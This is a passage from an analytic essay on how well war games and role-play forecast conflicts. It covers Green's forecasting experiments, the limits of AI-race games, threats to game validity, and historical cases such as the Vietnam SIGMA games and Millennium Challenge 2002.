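Students did this well although they had little in common with the people they played. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) had advised that players should be somewhat similar to the real decision-makers. Green tested this advice using a conflict over investment at a steel company. In eight groups, he gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial or planning roles to those good with numbers. Five of those groups predicted the real decision, as did five of the nine with random casting. The result is mildly encouraging for AI games,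 which can rarely recruit a president, but 17 groups are too few to rule out a sizeable benefit from better casting.

### The published objections

The *International Journal of Forecasting* printed several replies alongside Green's article. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, objected to one of the six conflicts, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a product. Nobody played the consumers, so the opposing sides never met. This was also the only conflict in which the game theorists did better than the role-players, with 84% correct against 76%. Without it, the game theorists scored 28%, about the same as guessing, and the role-players scored 61%.

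Armstrong then left out each of the other five conflicts in turn. The role-play average stayed between 56% and 69%, while the game theorists' average stayed between 22% and 33%, so no single conflict produced the gap. He also checked whether Green had chosen conflicts that were unusually hard to guess. Role-play reduced errors by about the same amount in the three conflicts students had found easiest and the three they had found hardest.

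These checks are useful, but Armstrong was not a neutral commentator. He and his colleagues had collected the role-play results for four of the six conflicts, and his 2001 chapter had already reported 56% accuracy for role-play against 16% for unaided judgement. He also writes that he expected reviewers to reject Green's article, so with the editor's permission he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to their substantive concerns.

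Most of the other criticism concerned game theory. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2002), in *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models*, and Goodwin, in a separate reply, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. According to a blog summary of the debate, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), Bolton argued that designing a role-play already requires game theory. Designers do have to decide which parties matter and what they can choose. But Green gave everyone the same design, so the design can't explain why the students who acted did so much better than those who only read. Bolton's point is more serious for AI games, whose designers have to choose the parties and options without knowing the outcome.

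The same blog post summarises a reply by Wright, who doubted that game theory could forecast one-off conflicts. He suggested that role-play succeeds because most people have some experience of disputes, but may not see its relevance to a steel company or a dam until they are caught up in the argument themselves. Researchers could test this by stopping a role-play shortly before the end and asking each player to forecast both how it would finish and what the real parties did. If his explanation is correct, role-play should help least when nothing in the players' lives resembles the situation.

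It is also unclear how much game theory the game theorists used. Green had five economics students rate, from 0 to 10, how much the experts applied game theory in explaining their forecasts, and the average score was 2.2. The experiments therefore show that game theorists forecast badly when given a few pages and no pay, but not that a carefully built model would have failed.

For war games, the comparison with unaided judgement matters more, because most organisations use unaided judgement. Green cites a survey of 59 professional forecasters in which 85% said their organisations predicted competitors' actions by asking experts, while 7% said they used role-play. But the unaided judgements in his 2002 experiments came mainly from students. A ministry would ask someone who had studied the other side for years, and the experiments included no such group.

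### The results for eight conflicts

Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that the objections didn't threaten his conclusion, and he invited supporters of game theory to repeat the research. He then extended it himself in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005). He looked up the kinds of conflict that researchers had already tried to predict with game theory, such as competition between a few familiar rivals or over a shared resource. He added three conflicts that fitted these descriptions and dropped the drug company case.

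The game theorists did improve, from 26% correct on the five older conflicts to 39% on the new ones. The role-players were right 61% of the time on the older conflicts and 63% on the new ones. Over all eight, the role-players averaged 62%, while the game theorists and the students using unaided judgement both averaged 31%.

| Conflict | Chance | Students guessing | Game theorists | Students acting | Error reduction |
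|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest: Dutch artists seek state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% | 24% |
| 55% Pay Plan: American football players seek a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% | 44% |
| Distribution Channel: an appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% | 68% |
| Telco Takeover: one telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
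| Zenith Investment: managers decide whether to build steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% | 47% |
| Personal Grievance: an employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% | 30% |
| Water Dispute: Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| Nurses Dispute: hospital nurses strike over pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% | 64% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% | 47% |

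The last column gives the share of the game theorists' errors that role-play removed:

error reduction = (error of the comparison method − error of role-play) / error of the comparison method

In Distribution Channel, the game theorists were wrong 77% of the time and the role-players 25%, an error reduction of (77 − 25) / 77, or 68%. Green counted one of the options, "either A or B", as correct in 2002 but as half right in 2005, which lowered the game theorists' accuracy from 31% to 23%. Using the older figure would lower the error reduction only slightly, to 64%.

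These results surprise most people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and mediators how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers were 50% for game theorists, 40% for student role-players and 30% for students guessing.

Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 tries. Armstrong's part in the earlier work doesn't explain the result either. Role-play forecasts were right an average of 55% of the time in the three conflicts taken from his studies and 66% in the five that Green ran himself.

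Hindsight is a more worrying possibility. The lists of decisions for six of the eight conflicts were compiled after the conflicts ended, and a person who knows the outcome may write an account that leads towards it. But all the forecasters read the same account, so this could more easily raise everyone's scores than create the gap between them. Role-play was right 71% of the time on average in the two conflicts whose lists predate the outcome (55% Pay Plan and Nurses Dispute), compared with 59% in the other six. Two conflicts are too few to settle the matter, and Green called for more tests on unresolved conflicts.

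### Why the commonest outcome did better than a single run

A single role-play gave the wrong forecast 38% of the time. But when Green used the most common outcome among all the groups that played a conflict as the forecast, it was correct in seven of the eight conflicts. The most common forecast by game theorists was correct in three.

This works because the correct outcome doesn't have to occur in most runs, just more often than any other. In Telco Takeover, only four groups in ten reached the real decision, but the other six were split among three alternatives, each less common. If each run has a 60% chance of reaching the real decision and three wrong decisions share the remaining 40% equally, then in ten runs the real decision will occur more often than any other about 91% of the time.

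Repeating a role-play doesn't help if the players tend towards the wrong answer. In Artists Protest, the government gave in to the artists' demands, but only four of the 14 groups predicted this, and a different outcome was more popular. With 1,000 more groups, the same wrong answer would probably have won by a more convincing margin. The seven successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a method that picked the right outcome in only 60% of conflicts would still get at least seven out of eight right about one time in nine.

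An organiser who reports only the most common outcome can also leave out a useful warning. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. The chance that the contract would be cancelled was 12% according to unaided judgement and 42% according to role-play. Both methods made an agreement more likely, but the contract was cancelled. Someone who had seen the role-plays would still have had much more reason to prepare for that. This matters especially when war games are used to prevent harm, because a disaster in four runs out of ten deserves attention even if the other six end well.

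### Imagining the other side

Experts are often told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested whether that is enough to make accurate forecasts. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year organisational behaviour students to think about how each party would see the situation before making a forecast. Across nine conflicts, the experts were right 31% of the time and the novices 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

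This partly fills the gap left by the earlier experiments, because people with more relevant training also did badly. It also suggests that the benefit of role-playing comes from the interaction. Someone who imagines both sides of a negotiation can let an offer succeed because it seems reasonable, but a player has to make the offer to another person, who may be offended by it or want something else.

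If that is the reason, the result doesn't support every exercise that involves roles. In RAND's Day After exercises, players represent different departments on one committee, but nobody plays China. The most similar of Green's conflicts is Zenith Investment, in which ten managers of one company argued over a decision, and 59% of the groups predicted it correctly. A Day After exercise might therefore predict fairly well what a real committee would recommend. But when its members discuss how China would respond, they are only imagining the other side, a method that was hardly more accurate than guessing.

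No independent team appears to have replicated Green's experiments as of late 2026. Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence (2012), in *Wisdom of group forecasts*, studied role-playing in groups that had to agree on sales forecasts, but forecasting sales is a different task from predicting how a dispute will end. Green asked game theorists to repeat his work, and Armstrong says they didn't answer his own appeals for suitable conflicts. The evidence that role-play roughly doubles accuracy thus comes almost entirely from two collaborators and about nine conflicts. The effect is large enough to take seriously, but an independent team might well find a smaller one.

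### From one decision to an AI race

In presenting their AI game, Avin and colleagues write that role-plays have "a track record of high forecasting, strategic and educational utility". They cite Green and Armstrong's work as evidence that role-play forecasts better than unaided judgement "in certain situations". That qualification matters because the experimental situations differ a good deal from a race to build transformative AI.

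Green's students knew who the parties were and had to predict one decision that the real parties were about to make. They chose from a short list that contained the actual decision or something close to it. In Intelligence Rising, players can propose almost any policy action, and the four teams together take 32 to 48 of these in a game, not counting research.

Errors accumulate over a series of decisions. Imagine a path to disaster on which China steals an American company's model, the company conceals the theft, the president declines to regulate, the company releases a more powerful model despite a failed safety test, and Beijing rejects an offer of talks. Suppose players predict each step correctly 62% of the time, and that being right about one makes them no more likely to be right about the next. The chance that they get the whole path right is:

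0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 0.09

Guessing, with a 28% chance of being right at each step, would find the path about once in 600 attempts. A 9% chance is far better, but the path would still be wrong as a forecast about ten times out of eleven.

The steps might not be independent. Players who understand the Chinese government well could be right about both the theft and the talks, which would raise the figure. It still couldn't exceed 62%, because the whole path can't be likelier than its least certain step. Organisers could also have ten groups play each step and continue from the most common outcome. If that outcome were right seven times out of eight, as in Green's experiments, the chance for all five steps would rise to about 51%. But one forecast would then take 50 runs, and in most AI games, players go through the story only once.

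Even 62% is probably too high for a single step, since Green's lists gave players a fair chance of guessing right. In a rough model, a group either reaches the real decision for good reasons or picks from the list at random. To score 62% when chance is 28%, it must reach the decision for good reasons about 47% of the time. In an open game, a random action would hardly ever match the real one, so 47% is a better starting point, and the chance of getting five steps right falls to about 2%.

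An AI game may also depend on events that aren't human decisions, such as whether a new system obeys its developers. Players can show how a company might react to a disobedient system, but the facilitator has to decide whether it disobeys or leave that to a dice roll. None of Green's eight conflicts depended on an unknown technology, so we can't infer from his results how accurate those rulings are.

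Players may predict the ending better than the route, however, because many routes can lead to the same ending. If a company lost control of its model in most runs, whether or not anyone had stolen the model and whoever was president, the exact order of events would matter less. Avin and colleagues suggest looking for outcomes like this, which different strategies all lead to. An ending that most runs share is worth investigating, but Green's experiments don't show how often such endings come true, because he never asked anyone to predict the end of a long series of decisions.

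Green's method fits some smaller questions about AI much better. Organisers could ask whether a company will release a particular model after outside testers object, or whether China will accept a specific proposal for inspections at the next round of talks. They would write down the possible decisions beforehand, have ten groups act out each case, and ask specialists who hadn't played to make their own forecasts. Within months they could see whose forecasts were right. Green estimated that ten role-plays with six students each, including the time to write the briefing, would cost as much as 50 hours of an expert's time. Twenty such questions would take the equivalent of about 1,000 expert hours, fewer than the 1,400 player-hours that RAND's series had used by October 2025.

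## Why a game's result may not carry over to the world

Green could check his role-plays against the real outcomes because the conflicts had already ended. Most AI games are about events that haven't happened, so readers have to consider whether a fault in the game could have produced its result. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel (2006) uses the term "artifacts" for faults that distort cause and effect within a game. Rubel, who chaired the war-gaming department at the US Naval War College, warns that a large, expensive game can look successful and still be worthless, and that people who have invested heavily in it have little reason to criticise it.

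### Players who aren't the decision-makers

Few AI games include anyone who would make the real decisions. That matters less if experts and other people play alike, and a large experiment on nuclear weapons gives some evidence that they do. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 runs of SIGNAL, an online game in which three players each control an imaginary country for five rounds. Players score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping their territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In 209 runs they had only high-yield weapons, and in the other 216 they also had smaller, more precise ones and some that disable electronics. The experiment mainly tested whether the extra weapons made nuclear use more likely, but players also reported their backgrounds, so experts can be compared with everyone else.

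Groups with more players from national security jobs were not significantly more likely to use nuclear weapons, but each additional such player raised the odds that someone would use a high-yield weapon by about 40%. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of using nuclear weapons first, a result of borderline significance. Reddie and Goldblum tested six characteristics against several outcomes, so chance could explain one or two of these differences. They also recruited partly through a university laboratory and an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so few of their "experts" can have been involved in a real nuclear decision.

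Research outside war games suggests the same. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) re-examined experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and reports that elites responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz caution that if many of the experiments had no effect on anyone, the two groups would look alike whether or not they think alike.

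Organisers can reduce doubt about whether a game's result carries over by running the same game with different kinds of players and reporting each group's results separately. An AI game could compare students with company staff, or Americans playing the Chinese government with Chinese players in the same role. If the groups behave alike, the result probably doesn't depend on who played. If they differ, the organisers know which roles need more suitable players.

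### Missing stakes and a known ending

Rubel observed that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. Nobody dies in a game, and no subordinate commander objects to being put in danger. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost groups of landing ships because they had left them exposed. Players also have no reason to save anything for after the last move, so last-minute attacks in Intelligence Rising are hard to interpret.

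SIGNAL's players knew which round was the last, so its results can show whether they were more likely to use nuclear weapons in it. Reddie and Goldblum's published coefficients imply that someone used a nuclear weapon in 310 of the 425 runs, and that in 41 of these the first use came in the last round. Of the 156 runs with no nuclear use before the last round, 26% had it in that round. If every run had four earlier rounds, the comparable chance in each of those averaged about 22%. The last-round increase was therefore small, although it might be much larger in a game where second place earns nothing.

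Taking away the opponent changed the results more. Reddie and Goldblum gave 208 people written descriptions of similar crises and asked them to advise their country's leader. About 33% of those who had only high-yield weapons included nuclear use in their recommendations, compared with 64% of those who also had the smaller ones. In the game, players used nuclear weapons in 73% of runs with either arsenal. The people who gave written advice could recommend as many actions as they liked, and they could add a nuclear strike without risking retaliation because they had no opponent. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's first choice, the difference between the two advice groups was no longer statistically significant.

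A game gives players an opponent, but Tecott doubts that any designer can reproduce the stress of a decision that could destroy cities. Organisers can at least roll a die after each late round to decide whether to continue, so that players don't know which round is the last. They can also test the effect of time pressure by giving some groups 20 minutes for a decision and others two hours. If only the hurried groups attack, the result applies to a sudden crisis, but not to one that develops over months.

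### Rules that contain the answer

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists built rival games about the Cold War. In the mathematicians' game, the players between them managed 19 countries with simplified economies, and could see one another's boards. A table gave the effects of a hydrogen bomb as fixed percentages of a country's capital, population and military forces. In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other almost at once, and the player for the Middle East then occupied both countries. The last run also ended in atomic war. The social scientists' game was freer and relied on players' knowledge of each country's politics and culture. Nobody in it ever used a nuclear weapon.

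*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the two games, attributes the difference to realism. The social scientists' players felt responsible for a possible catastrophe, and some who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. That is plausible, but the games also differed in their players and rules, and the mathematicians' players may not have taken their game seriously. Someone who watched only one of the games could have reached the opposite conclusion about how easily a nuclear war starts from someone who watched only the other.

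Critics said the mathematicians' numbers only hid the personal judgement they were meant to keep out of the play. Many AI games have the same problem, because a rule that sets how much safety research lowers the risk of disaster depends on somebody's theory of AI safety, even if it looks like arithmetic.

Modern experiments also produce very different rates of nuclear use. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 people played in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary state. No team used nuclear weapons in a mild crisis and 9% did in a severe one, whereas players used them in 73% of SIGNAL's runs. SIGNAL's players competed for points on a map, while these teams discussed a crisis and filled in a plan. We can't infer from either percentage how often real governments would use nuclear weapons.

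Comparisons within a game are more trustworthy, because the groups being compared play under the same rules. Schneider and her co-authors randomly gave some teams a tool for hacking and disabling the enemy's nuclear command system. Other teams learned that the enemy could do this to them, and the rest were given both conditions or neither. Many scholars had expected the vulnerable teams to strike first out of fear. In the severe crisis, nuclear weapons were used by 21% of teams that had the tool and were not vulnerable, 11% of teams that had the tool and were vulnerable, and none of the teams without the tool. Only about ten teams in these figures used nuclear weapons, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the result contradicted a common theory, so it is harder to explain as something the designers built into the game.

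A good way to check the rules is to have two people who disagree each write their own rules for a game about the same question. If players race to build advanced AI both under rules written by an optimist about AI safety and under rules written by a pessimist, the race is less likely to result from either designer's theory. SIGNAL's designers published their manual, so other researchers can change a rule and see whether the result changes.

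### One person's rulings

The organisers of the Naval War College's Global 2000 game wanted to study fast decisions by military commanders. They gave the role of national leadership to a small group of experts on their own staff. Under pressure from the game's directors, these experts made quick, aggressive decisions, which allowed the commanders to attack first and win overwhelmingly. The official report praised the speed of computer-networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the leadership's behaviour was so unrealistic that it invalidated this conclusion.

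In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) warn that a sponsor could use a game's umpires, the staff who rule on moves, to get the result it wants, for example to justify a weapons programme. An honest umpire can also bias a game without noticing. For example, an umpire who believes that AI companies can't keep secrets might let most attempts to steal them succeed.

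Dice don't solve this, because someone still has to set the odds, and dice also add luck. In a board game at the college, a small fleet destroyed a larger one after five hits in a row, each with a one-in-five chance, which should happen about three times in ten thousand. A player complained that it had become a game of dice rather than of capabilities. Such a fluke would hardly matter over a thousand runs, but most war games are run only once.

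Both nuclear experiments avoided umpires. In SIGNAL, fixed rules determined the outcomes. Schneider and her co-authors gave every team the same two crises, whatever it did in the first, which makes the teams easy to compare but removes the opponent. Interaction with an opponent is probably why role-play was accurate in Green's experiments. AI games that need an opponent could instead have two outside umpires rule separately on the same written moves. If the umpires disagree about half of the important moves, the ending depends more on the choice of umpire than on the players. Tecott suggests basing military rulings on models of how forces fight. There is no comparable model of whether an advanced AI will obey its developers, so organisers should run that part of a game under several different assumptions.

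### What four out of four shows

All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise thought a back channel to Beijing would help. Suppose that a share *r* of all similar groups would think so. If the runs are independent, the chance that four groups in a row do is *r*⁴, which is about 5% when *r* is 47%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence (one-sided), the four runs therefore rule out rates below 47%, but not a rate of 50% or 60%. For *n* runs that all give the same result:

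lowest compatible rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs with the same result | Lowest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 43 of 43 | 93% |

The calculation also works in reverse. Something that never happens in four runs could still happen in as many as 53% of similar ones.

These limits apply to similar players in the same game, not to how states or companies would behave. If a rule forces a result, running the game 1,000 times instead of four will raise the lower limit to 99.7% but won't make the result any less artificial.

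The calculation also assumes that the organisers chose what to count beforehand. If 20 unrelated ideas would each come up in half of all groups, the chance that at least one comes up in all four runs is 1 − (1 − 0.5⁴)²⁰, or about 72%. An analyst who searches the notes afterwards for something that every group mentioned will probably find it.

Comparing two versions of a game takes many runs. Even after 425 runs, SIGNAL's results are compatible with the smaller weapons making nuclear use anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 9 points more common. If a policy cut the rate of disaster from 70% to 50%, organisers would need about 90 runs with the policy and about 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kwa compared a cautious Washington with a cautious Beijing using one run of each.

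### Runs that aren't independent

Rubel describes a large military organisation that combined the results of many war games and gave more weight to those that came up more often. But the organisation mostly recorded what senior experts said about the games, and the same experts tended to be invited to one game after another. An expert who repeated a favourite theory at five games could therefore have it recorded as five separate findings.

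Runs with the same facilitator have a similar problem, and there is a standard formula for how much information they lose:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *m* is the number per facilitator and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike one facilitator's runs are, from 0 (no more alike than runs by different facilitators) to 1 (identical). Three facilitators ran the 43 games in the Intelligence Rising study, about 14 each. Nobody has measured *ρ* for these games. If it were 0.2, the 43 games would count as about 12 independent ones, and the lower limit for a pattern seen in every game would drop from 93% to 78%. If each facilitator's rulings completely determined the pattern, there would be only three independent observations and the limit would be 37%. The three facilitators also shared lessons with each other, so even 37% may be too high.

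Running a game again with new players helps, but if the facilitator or scenario stays the same, it can still influence the result. The best remedy is for another team to run the game from a published manual without the original organisers in the room. Goldblum and Reddie consider this kind of repetition essential for a game to count as an experiment.

### A better-designed AI game

One experiment has already applied some of these remedies to a question about AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS randomly varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, but, as in SIGNAL, this rules out only effects large enough to detect with the number of games played.

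Organisers could test in the same way whether inspections of AI laboratories reduce cheating on an agreement to slow down. They would toss a coin for each group to decide whether its agreement includes inspections, and keep everything else the same. Umpires from outside the project would rule on the moves. Before the first run, the organisers would write down what counts as cheating, and specialists who weren't playing would register forecasts of how often it would happen in each version. If the forecasts were right for both versions, the games added little to what the specialists already knew.

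The organisers would also have to publish every run, including dull ones and those that broke down. Suppose 5 of 20 runs end in war. If they write up all 5 but only 5 of the 15 peaceful ones, readers will think half the runs ended in war. The open archive described in the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) gives researchers a place to put such records.

Professional Wargaming tells organisers to make sure the sponsor's side can lose and its ideas can fail. An AI company testing its own emergency plan should therefore design the game so that the opposing players can defeat the plan.

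Comparing two versions of a game with 90 runs of each would take 180 games, and Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43. A shorter game about a single decision is more practical. Schneider and her co-authors collected decisions from 115 teams in sessions of about three hours. Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found that they behave differently from human experts.

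Tighter control also makes a game less realistic. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that the advantage of games over other methods is that people behave more as they would in the world. According to Tecott's summary of their advice, the choices that make a game more absorbing can make it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor. For example, a game that allows only two answers to an inspection treaty is easy to analyse, but players can't propose a third that the organisers didn't expect.

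### The defence of exploratory games

Many designers would reply that they use games to explore, not to run experiments. Goldblum and Reddie accept that one run can be enough to explore a problem or learn what information officials would need. They complain that people often treat such a game as if it had answered a specific question.

The reply holds when someone can check the discovery without relying on the game. In one exercise that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help after a disaster. Anyone could confirm that rule by looking it up, so it didn't matter whether the players were typical, the umpire was fair or the imaginary disaster was likely.

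The reply fails once the organisers say what usually happens or what a policy would achieve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as a way to explore plausible futures, but they also conclude that good outcomes "almost always require coordination" between rivals. That claim needs evidence about both frequency and cause. It may well be true, but the games can't establish it, because the designers wrote the rules that make uncoordinated races dangerous.

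Rubel would go further and give no weight to how often something happens across different games. He prefers to combine findings from each game, such as a faulty command arrangement in one and a shortage of weapons in another. This is good advice for games with different rules and purposes, but it is too strict for repeated runs of a single design, where counting is the only way to tell a common response from one group's odd idea.

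## What war games foresaw and what happened next

A few older war games have good enough records to compare what players found with what happened later, and to see whether anyone used the findings in the meantime. The popular accounts of these games are usually neater than the records.

### The Navy's games against Japan

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, repeatedly played out a war against Japan. One former student, Chester Nimitz, commanded the Pacific Fleet in World War II. In a 1960 lecture at the college, he said players had re-enacted the war there in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". The Hoover Institution ends the quotation there, though its history of the games calls it part of a myth. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Saving Nimitz's Graybook* gives the rest of the sentence, in which Nimitz makes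 an exception for Japan's suicide air attacks: "we had not visualized those".

Even the full sentence is weaker evidence than it seems. Nimitz was praising the college to its own students, 15 years after the war. If enough people play enough games, they will try almost every plausible move, and an officer who has watched them will seldom be surprised. But that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted which move Japan would make. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet, whatever the students had tried in Newport. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning* reports a lecture in which the historian Craig Symonds paraphrased Nimitz as saying that the games had anticipated these events "at some level", a claim that is even harder to disprove.

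The Navy's leaders in Washington often ignored the games. It didn't help that William Sims, the college's first president after the First World War, had testified to Congress against the secretary of the Navy. According to the Hoover Institution's history, the games influenced the Navy through the students. The games cast doubt on the Navy's assumptions about a Pacific campaign and supported the case for aircraft carriers and for troops who could land on hostile shores. Many officers first thought seriously about aircraft and submarines while playing, and some later planned the campaigns of the real war.

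This is the most encouraging of the older cases, because people who had played the games later made the decisions. But it is hard to tell how much the games helped, because the same officers also attended lectures and served at sea, and American shipyards eventually built them far more ships than Japan had.

### Vietnam and the SIGMA games

The SIGMA games, which the Pentagon ran from 1962 to 1967, tested the policy of bombing North Vietnam before the US government adopted it. The Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam, were defeating the government of South Vietnam. Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official, believed that bombing the North would save the South.

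The first of the two games in 1964 lasted from 6 to 9 April. It had three teams of about 15 people and two moves, according to the archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. The American team bombed North Vietnam, which responded by sending more troops south. By the end, the Americans could either expand the war and risk fighting China, as they had in Korea, or back down and lose credibility. In September, senior officials including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay played a second game, which ended in stalemate. *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a CIA history whose author played in the April game, describes both results.

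The real bombing campaign was under way by early March 1965. North Vietnam didn't give in, the United States sent large numbers of ground troops, and Saigon fell ten years later. The games were right on the most important question. In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) found the same basic warning throughout the series, despite changes in players, scenarios and rules. The organisers had already concluded after the 1962 game that American troops sent into such a war would "be there for some time".

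The general finding about bombing is much better evidence of foresight than the close match between one date in the September game and the real one. The officer playing the president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game's calendar, and President Johnson sent them ten days later, on 8 March. If the game's date could have fallen anywhere in a year, it had about a 6% chance of coming within ten days of the real one (21 days out of 365). But a game contains many dated moves. If ten of them had a real counterpart during that year, the chance that at least one would come that close by luck is about 45%.

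The games also compare well with an official forecast. On 9 October 1964, a few weeks after the second game, the US intelligence agencies judged in a formal estimate that bombing would probably lead North Vietnam to suspend its attacks in the South for a while. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and correctly expected more attacks.

But the bureau and others reached that view without relying on a game. Earlier in 1964 a committee under Robert Johnson of the State Department had studied Rostow's idea and concluded that it wouldn't work. Many CIA officers also thought the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from within South Vietnam, so bombing the North could have only a limited effect. CIA and other intelligence officers were well represented on all three teams in April, including the one that controlled the game. The games may therefore have dramatized an opinion that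 experts already held.

LeMay complained that the games gave too little weight to airpower. He was wrong about the war, but he had identified the ruling that determined the result. The umpires couldn't observe how much bombing North Vietnam would tolerate, so they had to decide. Their director thought it could probably absorb any amount of punishment that the South could deliver. If LeMay had been the umpire, the same moves might have produced an American victory.

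Hardly anyone with power acted on the warning. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown they were ineffective. He apparently got no answer. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond Defence Secretary Robert McNamara to the president. But *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reported that Robert Johnson thought the president had probably seen his committee's conclusions.

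Accounts also conflict on how the games affected the players. Schneider and Ganz write that the games made John McCone, the CIA's director, less confident in bombing. But according to the CIA's history, about six weeks after the April game he was arguing that air attacks might be decisive. He attended only one session of the September game and, according to a former assistant, "hated all war games".

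As Robert Johnson admitted, the warning was also weak because his committee couldn't suggest any other strategy that would have prevented a communist victory. Officials who refused to accept that outcome felt they had no alternative to escalation. A better forecast wouldn't have changed this, though it might have helped them see that escalation would probably bring the same outcome with much greater losses.

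### The fleet that sank in ten minutes

The US military's war game Millennium Challenge 2002 cost $250 million, took two years to prepare and involved more than 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the forces of a country resembling Iran or Iraq. He concluded that the Americans were going to attack, so he struck first. He sent orders by courier and signalled to aircraft with lanterns, which left the Americans no radio messages to intercept. According to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, he sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. The organisers then refloated most of the fleet and restricted Van Riper's tactics, and the American side won.

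Accounts differ on how many ships Van Riper destroyed, but his own report describes how the game's controllers reduced the number. The Pentagon released the report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), in 2024 with parts removed. An experienced naval officer had calculated the losses from the simulated missile hits. The controllers then ruled that Van Riper had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship. Van Riper wrote that they had worked backwards from the smallest fleet the Americans needed to continue.

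The report also describes a fault in the simulation that helped Van Riper by preventing American ships from shooting down missiles fired by aircraft. When the naval officer recounted the American losses without the hits from those missiles, they fell by one ship, so by his reckoning the fault doesn't explain the disaster.

The organisers had a reason to restart. Micah Zenko, an expert on war games, told Jones that about a fifth of the forces were taking part in live exercises on American bases, which couldn't continue realistically without the fleet. That justifies refloating the ships, but the American victory still isn't evidence that the plan worked. From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to his chief of staff. Under one set of rules for fighting at night, only the Americans could start a battle.

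The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and within days Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. In May, the Just Security essay *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026) argued that Van Riper had accurately predicted in the game what a country in Iran's position would do.

The comparison is only partly right. Van Riper's side struck first and sank a fleet, whereas in 2026 the United States and Israel struck first and destroyed most of Iran's conventional navy before it could put to sea. A June article in the *Iran War Series* from CIMSEC, a centre for the study of maritime security, credited American ships with a near-perfect record of stopping missiles, drones and small boats. The US military said that month that Iran had not hit any of its warships in the strait (Pitas, 2026, *US military says none of its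 warships struck in Strait of Hormuz*).

In September, Iran claimed to have hit two American destroyers with ballistic missiles (Naval Today, *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers*, 2026). A few days earlier, American commanders had reported that a carrier and a destroyer had evaded several attacks without casualties (Ben Ari, *US hits 3 Iranian tankers after IRGC fires missiles at Navy warships*, 2026). Even if Iran's claim is true, two destroyers damaged after six months of war is far less than the war game's 19 ships in ten minutes.

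The broader lesson held up better. An August article in CIMSEC's *Warfighting* section concluded that the United States kept winning individual engagements but failed to control the strait, because Iran relied on scattered boats, missiles and drones. But the resemblance is fairly general, and Jones had already linked the same game to the difficulties the United States faced after invading Iraq in 2003. A three-week exercise contains so many events that a later writer can probably match some of them to almost any war against a weaker opponent.

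Alternatively, the Navy may have avoided disaster because it learned from the game and improved its defences, in which case the game helped prevent the losses it had shown. Van Riper doubted this and told Jones that some of the lessons "were never shared". The ships' performance in 2026 is consistent with either explanation.

### Closing the Strait of Hormuz

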